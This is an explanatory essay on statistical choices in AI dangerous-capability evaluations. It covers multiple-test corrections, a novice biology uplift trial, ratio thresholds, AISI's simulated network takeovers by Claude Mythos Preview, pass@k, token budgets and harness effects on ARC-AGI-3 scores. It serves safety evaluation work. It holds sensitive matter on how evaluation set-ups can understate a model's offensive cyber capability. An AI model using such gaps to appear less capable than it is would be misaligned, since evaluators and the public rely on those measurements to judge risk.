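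The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps more warnings than Bonferroni because its guarantee is weaker. It limits the average share of false warnings among those it keeps to 5%, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of any false warning. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for many kinds of positively correlated ones. It seems a better fit for safety testing, where one false warning among several real ones does little harm.

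Whether the change affects the verdict depends on how many warnings the company requires to trigger safeguards. In this example, both methods would trigger them if one warning is enough, but only Benjamini-Hochberg would if three are required. As with Bonferroni, a developer could weaken a warning by adding tests unlikely to find anything. The p-value of 0.03 counts only because three others are smaller. If the other four had all been 0.2 or more, its limit would have been 0.01 and it would not have counted.

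Naming one primary test in advance, as Marcus proposed for OpenAI's trial, removes the need for the correction. This works well if experts agree on a single bottleneck, but the company could miss a danger that the primary test doesn't measure.

A hierarchical model pools the tests by estimating the average difference across them and how much individual tests vary around that average, then pulling each noisy result towards it. Suppose each of the five tests puts the new model 3 points above the old one, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 2 points. Each p-value is 0.067, so neither the Bonferroni nor the Benjamini-Hochberg correction produces a warning. If all five tests measure the same ability and have independent errors, pooling cuts the standard error to 0.9 points and the p-value to 0.0004. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the pooled p-value is 0.026,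 which is still significant.

Pooling is the best of these methods at finding a modest gain spread over many tests. It works poorly for a model that excels at one dangerous task and is mediocre at the rest, because it shrinks the score on the dangerous task. The analyst also has to choose which tests to pool together, and can do so after seeing the scores.

All of these methods assume that the model is safe until the tests show otherwise. A company could instead assume that the model is dangerous and call it safe only if every test separately shows, at the 5% level, that it is below the danger line. This rule needs no correction for multiple tests, because a model that is above the line on even one test has at most a 5% chance of being wrongly cleared, however strongly the tests correlate. However, if 20 independent tests each cleared a safe model 80% of the time, only 1.2% of safe models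 would pass all of them, so the rule is practical only with a few precise tests.

### How much outsiders could check

Most of these methods need more information than the companies published. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviewed the biology tests of eight AI companies for Epoch AI. Ho and Berg counted ten tests for Anthropic's Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI gave less detail on each. They found nothing published on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had run any. Companies also rarely ran each other's tests. Ho and Berg thought o4-mini was about as capable overall as Opus 4, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell how it would have done in Anthropic's trial.

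About 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's were automatically graded question sets. Two of the three most common sets had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between leading models. The third, a virology test, still did, although some models had already outscored expert virologists, who averaged 22.1% in their own specialities. Ho and Berg, like Google DeepMind, considered high scores on question sets ambiguous because the questions leave out so much of real laboratory work.

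They also found a puzzling cut-off in Anthropic's trial. Besides the 2.8-times limit for acceptable risk, Anthropic had defined "significant additional risk" as a fivefold uplift. Since people with only the internet scored 25%, a fivefold uplift would mean a score of 125%. Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores, so readers could not tell whether a score of 125% was possible.

Ho and Berg nevertheless concluded that Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3. The tests did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they did not rule it out. The same evidence could have supported a statement that the danger was unproven, so the verdict depended on which claim Anthropic decided needed proof.

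Some companies disclosed much less. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that Meta reported testing whether Llama 4 could automate cyberattacks but gave no quantitative results. Secrecy is partly defensible in biology, where details of a test could help an attacker. Ho and Berg accepted this but thought it could not explain everything that was withheld, since revealing the possible range of a score is hardly dangerous.

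Most of the companies' safety frameworks supply few of the missing numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Eight companies scored 10% or less on setting quantitative thresholds for risk. Many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". OpenAI was a partial exception. One of its thresholds for AI self-improvement is reached when a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months.

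The grades involve judgement, and they cover what companies have published rather than what they do, so a company with precise internal rules could still score badly. But outsiders can't hold a company to rules it hasn't published, and Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks over time without clear justification.

### Writing the rule down

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard that addresses this problem. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and drew up 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each. For full credit, it must give the scores that would indicate a dangerous ability or its absence, and state whether the company chose them before running the test. It must also state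 what evidence would have overturned the conclusion, and whether the company had preregistered that interpretation publicly or with a credible third party.

Their model answer shows what such a rule might look like. An imaginary company tells the British and American government AI institutes beforehand that it will raise a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold:

- the model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks
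- it improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points
- testers get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time
- internal testing finds a major increase in threat in four or more scenarios
- more than half of an expert panel thinks the model needs stronger safeguards

If the conditions were independent and had the error rates used earlier, a three-of-five rule would flag 94% of dangerous models and only 0.1% of safe ones. Correlation between the conditions would make the rule less accurate. The rule also leaves companies some freedom, because one that runs ten benchmarks is more likely to meet the first condition than one that runs two. Counting the conditions equally may also be wrong, since a very large gain for novices would be alarming even if the other four conditions were not met.

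McCaslin and colleagues allow companies to change their interpretation after preregistering it, as long as they disclose the change. New tests can fail in unexpected ways, and a rigid rule would force a company to act on a score it knew to be wrong. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a company could earn full marks for a clear account of a bad test, though readers could at least see that the test was bad.

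Later reports met some of Stein-Perlman's complaints. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* separated the biology tests meant to rule out the company's next safety level, ASL-4, from additional automated tests for ASL-3, which made the purpose of each clearer. In its *ChatGPT agent* report, OpenAI treated the new product as High in biology although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the product had reached the threshold, a more cautious reading of uncertain results than it had given o3. Google DeepMind began to publish a separate *Frontier Safety Framework Report*, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro.

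Anthropic has since moved away from fixed cut-offs. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under the version of its safety policy adopted in February 2026. The new policy puts less emphasis on thresholds that rule a danger in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, with regular reports covering all the company's models. An overall assessment can consider evidence that a cut-off would ignore, including the quality of the tests. It also gives the company more room to decide, after seeing the results, which evidence matters most.

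## Choosing the outcome and the comparison group in trials of AI help with biology

Researchers running a trial have to decide which outcome counts as success and what to compare the AI model with. In the largest public laboratory trial of AI help for beginners, reported in February 2026, researchers found no significant benefit on their main outcome. They also estimated, from the same 153 people, that AI had probably made the individual tasks somewhat easier.

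### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps people with almost no laboratory experience do the kind of work needed to build a virus. The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They knew the goal of each task but had no instructions for reaching it.

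The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The other two tasks were a pipetting exercise and a measurement of RNA.

Hong and colleagues preregistered the primary outcome and a one-sided test before the participants started. They registered a fuller statistical plan during the study, before they learned who was in which group. That plan listed success at each task after pipetting as a secondary outcome.

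They also replaced the planned test with Fisher's exact test because so few people succeeded. After the laboratory work ended, they cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level, because the small amounts of material they had supplied made the original mark unrealistic. Changes like these can influence a result, but the people making them did not know which participants had used AI, so they could not tell which group a change would favour.

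### One trial, several answers

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The results on individual tasks looked better for AI.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Difference (points) | Ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary) | 5% | 7% | −1.4 | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | +13.6 | 1.25 | 0.059 |
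| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% | −2.8 | 0.85 | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | +6.3 | 1.54 | 0.192 |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | +3.8 | 1.58 | 0.290 |

There was a good reason to make success at all three core tasks the primary outcome. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, explains that someone who fails at any one of them cannot build a virus. But only nine participants succeeded at all three, so one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

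Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, which would have given the trial 90% power. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of finishing. Five people in the internet group finished, so at least 13 in the AI group would have had to finish for the difference to be significant. Even a doubled completion rate would have been reported as "no significant difference". Preregistration kept the researchers from switching to a more flattering outcome, but it did not make their chosen outcome more sensitive.

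The result for cell culture depends on which participants the analysis includes. The main analysis included everyone, treated the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as not completing the study, and gave a p-value of 0.059. Among the 128 who attended regularly, 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, and the p-value was 0.025. Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several secondary outcomes, arguing that each task measures a separate skill. A Bonferroni correction for the four secondary tests would have required a p-value of 0.0125, so neither result would have been statistically significant. Not correcting kept a possible warning visible, whereas in OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4, a possible warning was no longer statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple tests.

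They then wrote that AI "did improve cell culture performance", a firmer claim than a p-value of 0.059 supports. They had some other evidence, since the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average (p = 0.02).

Breaking the tasks into smaller steps made AI look even better. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps in the paper, or 16 of 17 in Active Site's public summary. These counts exaggerate the evidence, as Gary Marcus's coin-flip argument about GPT-4 does, because the same people did every task and nobody can reach a late step without passing the earlier ones. Hong and colleagues also used a statistical model based on the furthest step each person reached, which gave a probability of between 81% and 96% that AI helped, depending on the task. Getting further could matter in a longer project, but someone who has only started a task or requested materials is still far from finishing.

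Finally, they fitted a hierarchical model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in participants' skill. They chose this analysis after seeing the results and labelled it post-hoc. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range.

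The same statistical model gave a ratio of 1.32 for completing the core tasks, even though the AI group completed them slightly less often. The estimate is above 1 because the statistical model also uses results from tasks where the AI group did better. That is reasonable if AI helps with all the tasks in similar ways, but less convincing if AI is good at explaining cell culture and bad at choosing DNA fragments, as the participants' conversations with the AI models suggested.

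### What the trial ruled out

The 95% confidence interval for the primary outcome runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. A gain of 6.9 points would roughly double the internet-only completion rate. The finding of "no significant difference" is therefore compatible with a modest harm, a modest benefit or no effect.

An equivalence test is more useful for safety because it checks whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. The researchers first choose a margin, the smallest gain they would consider dangerous. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the gain and check whether its upper end is below the margin. If it is, they can reject a gain that large or larger at the 5% significance level, because only 5% of such intervals fall wholly below the true value. A full equivalence test also checks for an effect in the other direction, but a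 safety evaluator can usually ignore whether AI makes attackers less capable.

Hong and colleagues designed their trial to detect a benefit, not to test equivalence. Applying their interval method at the 90% level puts the upper end at about 5.4 points, so the verdict depends on the margin:

- The trial rules out a gain of 21.6 points, the effect its designers had planned to detect.
- It rules out a gain of 15 points, which one of the trial's authors, in a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gave as an example of a larger uplift.
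- It does not quite rule out a gain of 5 points, which would mean 50 more successes among 1,000 novices.

Choosing between these margins after seeing the 5.4 would be another forking path, so the margin has to be set beforehand, based on a judgement about harm. Parry, Williams and colleagues tried to inform that judgement with a survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They asked biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to imagine a later trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of people without it. Under that assumption, the median forecast for the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A developer could decide that doubling the risk is unacceptable and set the margin at that trial's fivefold uplift, or well below it to be careful.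 The forecasts are opinions, but they at least connect a trial result to the harm people are worried about.

Smaller margins need much larger trials. If 6% of people finish whether or not they have AI, researchers would need roughly 280 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a gain of 5 percentage points.

An equivalence test can also mislead if the task is too hard. If nobody in either group had finished, the upper end of the interval would have been about 3.4 points, and the trial would have ruled out a 5-point gain. That result would have shown that very few beginners can do the work in eight weeks, with or without AI, but it would have been little evidence about people with more time or skill. The actual trial's limits also apply only to the help that these participants managed to get. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded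 an image for a model to examine.

### How others read the result

Most summaries reported significance accurately but left out the uncertainty. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported "no significant uplift" and said that one fewer person had finished with AI than without it. A reader could easily conclude that AI had made no difference. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Llms Show 69% Cell Culture Success for Novices* used a secondary outcome in its headline and didn't mention there that 55% succeeded without AI.

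Active Site was more careful. It reported the lack of significance together with a "positive trend", and warned that its intervals were wide. But the range it gave for the uplift, 0.69 to 2.4 times, matches the post-hoc model, which Active Site did not explain in its summary. Comparing completion rates directly gives a wider range, 0.24 to 2.62. The upper ends are similar, so the choice matters little to someone worried about danger, but more to someone asking whether AI helped at all.

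The trial was still informative, because experts had expected much more. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median forecast was that 12% of participants would finish with only the internet and 27% with AI. Virologists were further off, predicting 30% and 40%. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small reduction seems about right, because the trial ruled out the 15-point gain people expected but not a smaller one.

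### Ratios and differences

In the laboratory trial, the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the comparison group's was larger for RNA measurement than for cell culture (1.58 against 1.25), but the difference between the rates was much smaller (3.8 percentage points against 13.6). A writer could alarm readers by saying that AI raised success at measuring RNA by more than half, or calm them by describing the same result as about four extra successes per hundred people.

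Anthropic compared scores as a ratio in its planning trial of Claude Opus 4 and used 2.8 times as the limit of acceptable risk. The table applies that limit to the trial's actual scores and to some other pairs of scores.

| Internet only | With AI | Difference (points) | Ratio | Below the 2.8 limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (actual) | 63% (actual) | 38 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 20% | 58% | 38 | 2.9 | No |
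| 50% | 88% | 38 | 1.8 | Yes |
| 5% | 15% | 10 | 3.0 | No |

The third row would pass even though people with AI produced nearly complete plans, while the last row would fail even though their plans were very poor. The ratio is also sensitive to small changes in the comparison group's score. If the internet-only group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the same 63% would have reached the limit. With only eight to ten people in a group, a shift of 2.5 points could easily happen by chance. If each group had nine people and individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from roughly 1.7 to 3.8, so the trial could not have shown whether the true uplift was above or below 2.8. Anthropic was right not to treat a result just under the limit as reassuring.

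Recruiting more skilled participants can make a ratio limit impossible to reach. If the highest possible score is 100%, no model can produce a 2.8-fold uplift once the comparison group scores above 36%. In a 2026 planning trial that Anthropic reported with Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 64% with AI and 37% with only the internet. A 2.8-fold uplift would have required a score of 104%. The AI-assisted score was almost the same as in the Opus 4 trial, but the ratio was only 1.7. The tasks and grading may have differed, so these figures can't be used to rank the models, but they show why a limit set for one group of people may not suit another.

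Ratios make sense when success is rare. If AI raises the share of would-be attackers who succeed from 1% to 3%, the expected number of successful attacks triples, although the difference is only 2 percentage points. Ratios make less sense for marks on a written plan, because a plan that earns 63% may contain one mistake that makes it useless. Publishing both groups' scores at least lets readers calculate either the ratio or the difference.

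### The previous model as the baseline

A company can also compare a new model with its predecessor. If the old model was safe and the new one is only slightly more capable, the new one is probably safe too. METR used this argument in its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, up from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. METR judged the model a "low-risk incremental improvement" with respect to greatly speeding up AI research and acquiring the resources to operate independently of humans.

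METR had earlier defined an incremental improvement as a gain no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. It acknowledged in a footnote that defining a safe step by the size of the resulting gain was circular, and said it would define future steps by inputs such as time or computing power.

Small increases in capability can also add up to a large one. Suppose a company accepts any new model that is no more than 1.3 times as capable as the last. After five new releases, the newest model could be 3.7 times as capable as the original (1.3⁵), although every release passed the check. The individual increases may not be statistically significant. If the original model succeeds in 10% of runs, each new model succeeds 1.3 times as often as the last, and the company gives each model 100 runs, a one-sided test between consecutive models will detect the improvement only 16% to 36% of the time. The fifth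 new model will succeed in 37% of runs, and a direct comparison with the original would detect the change almost every time.

METR looked beyond the single step and projected the growth of OpenAI's models, estimating that in a bad case their time horizon would reach 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It judged that even 20 hours would be too short a time horizon for either danger, partly because models tend to do worse in messy real situations than on its tests. This ties the comparison to an absolute level of risk, although METR chose the level by judgement and the projection assumes no sudden break in the trend. METR also relied on assurances from OpenAI without independently verifying them, including that OpenAI had shared any technique known to drastically improve the model's performance.

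Many errors cancel out when neighbouring models are compared, because both take the same tests. When METR removed seven tasks that looked faulty, the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rose by about 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's rose by the same proportion, so the comparison between them barely changed. But removing the tasks changed the absolute figure by more than the gap between the two models.

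Incremental checks are also much faster than trials with people. The laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to METR's post, while companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The post proposes running trials about twice a year and testing each model with benchmarks in between. The proposal covers only releases that a company can partly reverse, for example by tightening safeguards later, so it excludes models that anyone can download.

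This arrangement would work best if companies compared each new model with the one in the last full trial, not with the previous release. Two successive gains of 1.3 times would then appear as a total gain of about 1.7 times, and a company could decide in advance how large a total gain would require a new trial.

### Evidence on newer models

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The closest evidence is *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans), an analysis by RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio of conversations from the 2025 trial. It found that the models had often given wrong advice, so the participants' lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle, and that the advice had become more accurate by 2026. Newer models may therefore help novices more, though novices would still have to carry out the advice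 successfully in the laboratory.

The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected little change. After seeing the 2025 results, they gave a median prediction that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026. In a group of 77, that would be about five people, compared with four in 2025.

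## Effort and number of attempts in cyber and puzzle tests

Evaluators can rerun an AI model on a hacking test whenever they can pay for the computing, whereas repeating a laboratory trial with 153 people takes months. They have to choose how many attempts the model gets, how long each can last and when to stop improving the set-up. These choices can move the same model's score from zero to close to 100%.

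### A simulated attack on a company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A model must complete 32 steps to take over the network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

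AISI then received a newer checkpoint of the same model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this checkpoint finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If the two Mythos checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would beat the earlier one by at least the observed margin about 18% of the time by chance. But the newer checkpoint also finished a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which the earlier one had failed to complete.

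The choice of checkpoint affected public arguments about Mythos Preview. Some people said it was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), that was true of the early version, but the version Anthropic gave to outside companies was much stronger.

Even with the checkpoint fixed, the ten April runs support several headlines, each relevant to a different attacker.

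| Summary of the ten runs | Result | Attacker for whom it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress | 22 of 32 steps | A skilled person who can take over when the model gets stuck |
| Share of full completions | 3 of 10 | Someone with one chance at a target |
| Best run | All 32 steps | Someone who can keep trying at little cost |

Mythos Preview's runs varied widely. Three reached step 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's 16. (That comparison is unfair to Mythos Preview, because it excludes only that model's best runs.) Mythos Preview sometimes took over the whole network and otherwise did about as well as its predecessor, but a reader who saw only the averages, 22 steps against 16, might think it always got a bit further.

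News reports on the same tests gave opposite impressions. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* emphasised the successes. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported the reassuring conclusion that the model can't reliably attack hardened networks on its own, but AISI had not tested this. Its simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

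### The chance of at least one success

Pass@k is the chance that a model succeeds at least once in k attempts. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A 30% success rate per attempt therefore gives a 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts (1 − 0.7¹⁰).

The 30% estimate is uncertain because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. The chance of at least one success in ten more attempts could therefore be as low as 50%.

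Developers and institutes choose different values of k. In an appendix, Epoch AI lists pass@1 for AISI's hacking tests, pass@8 for an Anthropic test on financial programs, pass@12 for OpenAI's hacking challenges and pass@16 for OpenAI's simulated networks. The table shows pass@k for a single task at each of those four values.

| Success rate per attempt | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@12 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
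| 3% | 3% | 22% | 31% | 39% |
| 10% | 10% | 57% | 72% | 81% |
| 30% | 30% | 94% | 99% | 99.7% |

Readers can't convert between columns for a whole set of tasks. OpenAI's o3 solved 59% of professional-level hacking challenges in at least one of 12 attempts. This published figure is consistent with a success rate of about 7% per attempt, if the challenges were all equally hard for o3, or 59%, if o3 always solved some challenges and never solved the others.

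A high pass@k is most worrying if the attacker can retry freely and tell when an attempt has worked. Hackers usually know when they have got in, but someone asking for scientific advice may not know which of ten answers is correct. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested this difference on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. Letting models submit repeated answers raised their scores by 25 percentage points with feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 9 points without it. Even the 9 points may exaggerate the practical benefit, because a question counted as solved if any of the answers was correct.

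Retrying is also less useful against a defended target, because a failed attack may alert the target's staff, who can then block the next one. The success rate of a first attempt is a better guide there than pass@10, and AISI's 30% may overstate that rate because nobody was defending the network.

### What ten failures rule out

No model had completed Cooling Tower before the newer Mythos checkpoint, and Epoch AI gives every other model's score as 0 of 10. After ten failures, evaluators can be 95% confident only that a model's true success rate is below 26%, because a model that succeeds 26% of the time will still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. Someone who ran such a model ten times would have about a 95% chance of at least one success.

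If a model fails all n attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). After five failures the limit is 45%, which matters because AISI ran several older models only five times at the full budget on The Last Ones. Lowering the limit to 5% takes 59 straight failures, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the AI security company Irregular, runs of up to 50 million tokens on smaller hacking tasks cost about $10 each on average. At that price, running one task 299 times would cost about $3,000. A developer could afford this for the few tasks on which its verdict depends, though repeating every task 299 times would cost much more.

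### How long to let the model work

The 26% limit accounts for bad luck but not for ending each attempt too soon. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Evaluators who stopped at 10 million could probably have run Mythos Preview a thousand times without it ever completing the test. They would then have been 95% confident that its success rate was below 0.3%, which would have been correct at that budget but badly misleading about what the model could do with a larger one.

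The study with Irregular found a similar effect on smaller tasks. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. At that rate, each doubling adds about 5 points, so the model would reach about 35% with 100 million. If the threshold were 33%, whether the model reached it would depend on whether the evaluators set the budget at 50 million or 100 million tokens.

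AISI nevertheless keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens when it tracks progress over time. It acknowledges that this understates what models can do, but using the same limit for every model makes their results comparable. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. AISI estimates that the best current models can complete hacking tasks of roughly 2 hours 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of roughly 14 hours at the same success rate with 50 million.

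A shared token limit also affects comparisons between models, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI's estimated trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A low limit can therefore make progress look slower and each model look weaker.

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by setting a stopping rule before they start. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much a model's score rose over the last doubling of its token budget. They counted the model as having levelled off if the rise was less than about 0.3 percentage points, which is equivalent to 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. This threshold is strict for The Last Ones, which they analysed with five runs per model. One extra step in one run adds 0.6 points to the score, so a model counts as having levelled off only if none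 of its runs makes any progress in the second half of the budget.

By that measure, three of the five models they examined on The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, the newer Mythos checkpoint at a high score and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low one. More tokens would probably have raised Sonnet 4.5's score very little, so its low score is better evidence of inability than a low score from a model that was still improving, although a better harness could still have raised it.

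### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The harness can affect a score as much as the budget. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, and a model scores well by solving them in about as few actions as people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published the day OpenAI launched the model in September 2026, reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% on ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% on its Provider Adapter harness.

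The Standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface. The model gets everything it needs to solve the game but keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. These features preserve the models' hidden reasoning between requests and summarise long conversations so that they fit in memory (compaction).

ARC Prize tested both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

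| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher at the lowest effort setting with the Provider Adapter than at the highest setting with the Standard harness. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, so the lower Standard score was not simply the result of a smaller budget. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) quotes a note in OpenAI's announcement that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". Choosing the best setting afterwards could add only about 3 points with the Provider Adapter, while the choice of setting could change the score by 45 points with the Standard harness.

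ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare companies because every model gets the same interface. It also believes that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a further concern that a custom harness may contain its builders' intelligence. In one test, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a hand-made harness on a game the harness's makers knew, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. This is a strong argument against harnesses built for a particular game, but a weaker one against the Provider Adapter, which manages memory and contains no puzzle strategies.

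The two scores measure different things, but the comparison that spread mixed them. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, it set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7%. The Next Web admitted that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. Astra scored far higher than Sol either way, but the mixed comparison overstated the gain by about 37 points.

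### When to stop looking for mistakes

OpenAI had already investigated Sol's low score, which puzzled the company because Sol had completed a Pokémon game and solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company read Sol's attempts and found that the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

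This was a good investigation, prompted by a disappointing score. If Sol had scored 13.3% on a test of hacking power plants, the company might have been relieved, and nobody might have checked whether the model could retain its own plans. The same fault would then have produced false reassurance. Stein-Perlman complained of this kind of error in the 2025 model reports, saying that weak elicitation had lowered the scores.

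The opposite habit is to accept low scores and investigate only surprisingly high ones. Suppose a model is above a danger threshold, and each test has a 30% chance of wrongly placing it below. If evaluators repeat the test only after an alarming result and use the second result, the chance of false reassurance rises to 51% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3). If they repeat only reassuring results, it falls to 9% (0.3 × 0.3). However, repeating only reassuring results also makes false alarms more common, because a safe model correctly placed below the threshold by the first test can be wrongly placed above it by the second.

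These figures assume that the second test is another random draw with the same chance of error as the first. A real investigation can do better by finding a fault, which evaluators should fix whether that raises or lowers the score. But in a safety test, evaluators have good reason to search harder after a low score. A model that takes over a network without cheating has shown that it can, whereas a failure may be due to the model, the harness or the budget.

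Companies also change results after publishing them. The Next Web describes five figures that OpenAI changed in its Astra announcement. Sol's score on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, and the higher figure came from a reasoning level that OpenAI does not sell. Astra's rate of made-up answers went from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2%. Two Stanford researchers interviewed by Fortune used the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions to get the best score. Another researcher thought such changes were normal in the last hours before a launch, but wanted companies to explain what had changed whenever they revised a figure. Readers could then tell whether a company had corrected an error or rerun a test to get a better score.

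### Measuring a maximum and comparing models

OpenAI had published advice on these choices in May 2026. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to say what kind of claim a test is meant to support, and recommends a different set-up for each:

- To measure what a model can do, they should use the strongest credible harness, with the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have.
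- To compare models, they should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and choose a shared harness or a standard set of harnesses in advance.
- To test safeguards, they should mount the strongest attack that the relevant kind of attacker could credibly make.

Under this scheme, 99.9% is evidence of what Astra can do with OpenAI's tools, and 62.7% belongs in a comparison with other companies' models. AISI's practice also fits, since it uses 2.5 million tokens to follow the trend and up to 100 million to see how far a model can get. For programming benchmarks, Epoch AI similarly recommends a standard harness for comparisons and leading commercial products for measuring the best available performance.

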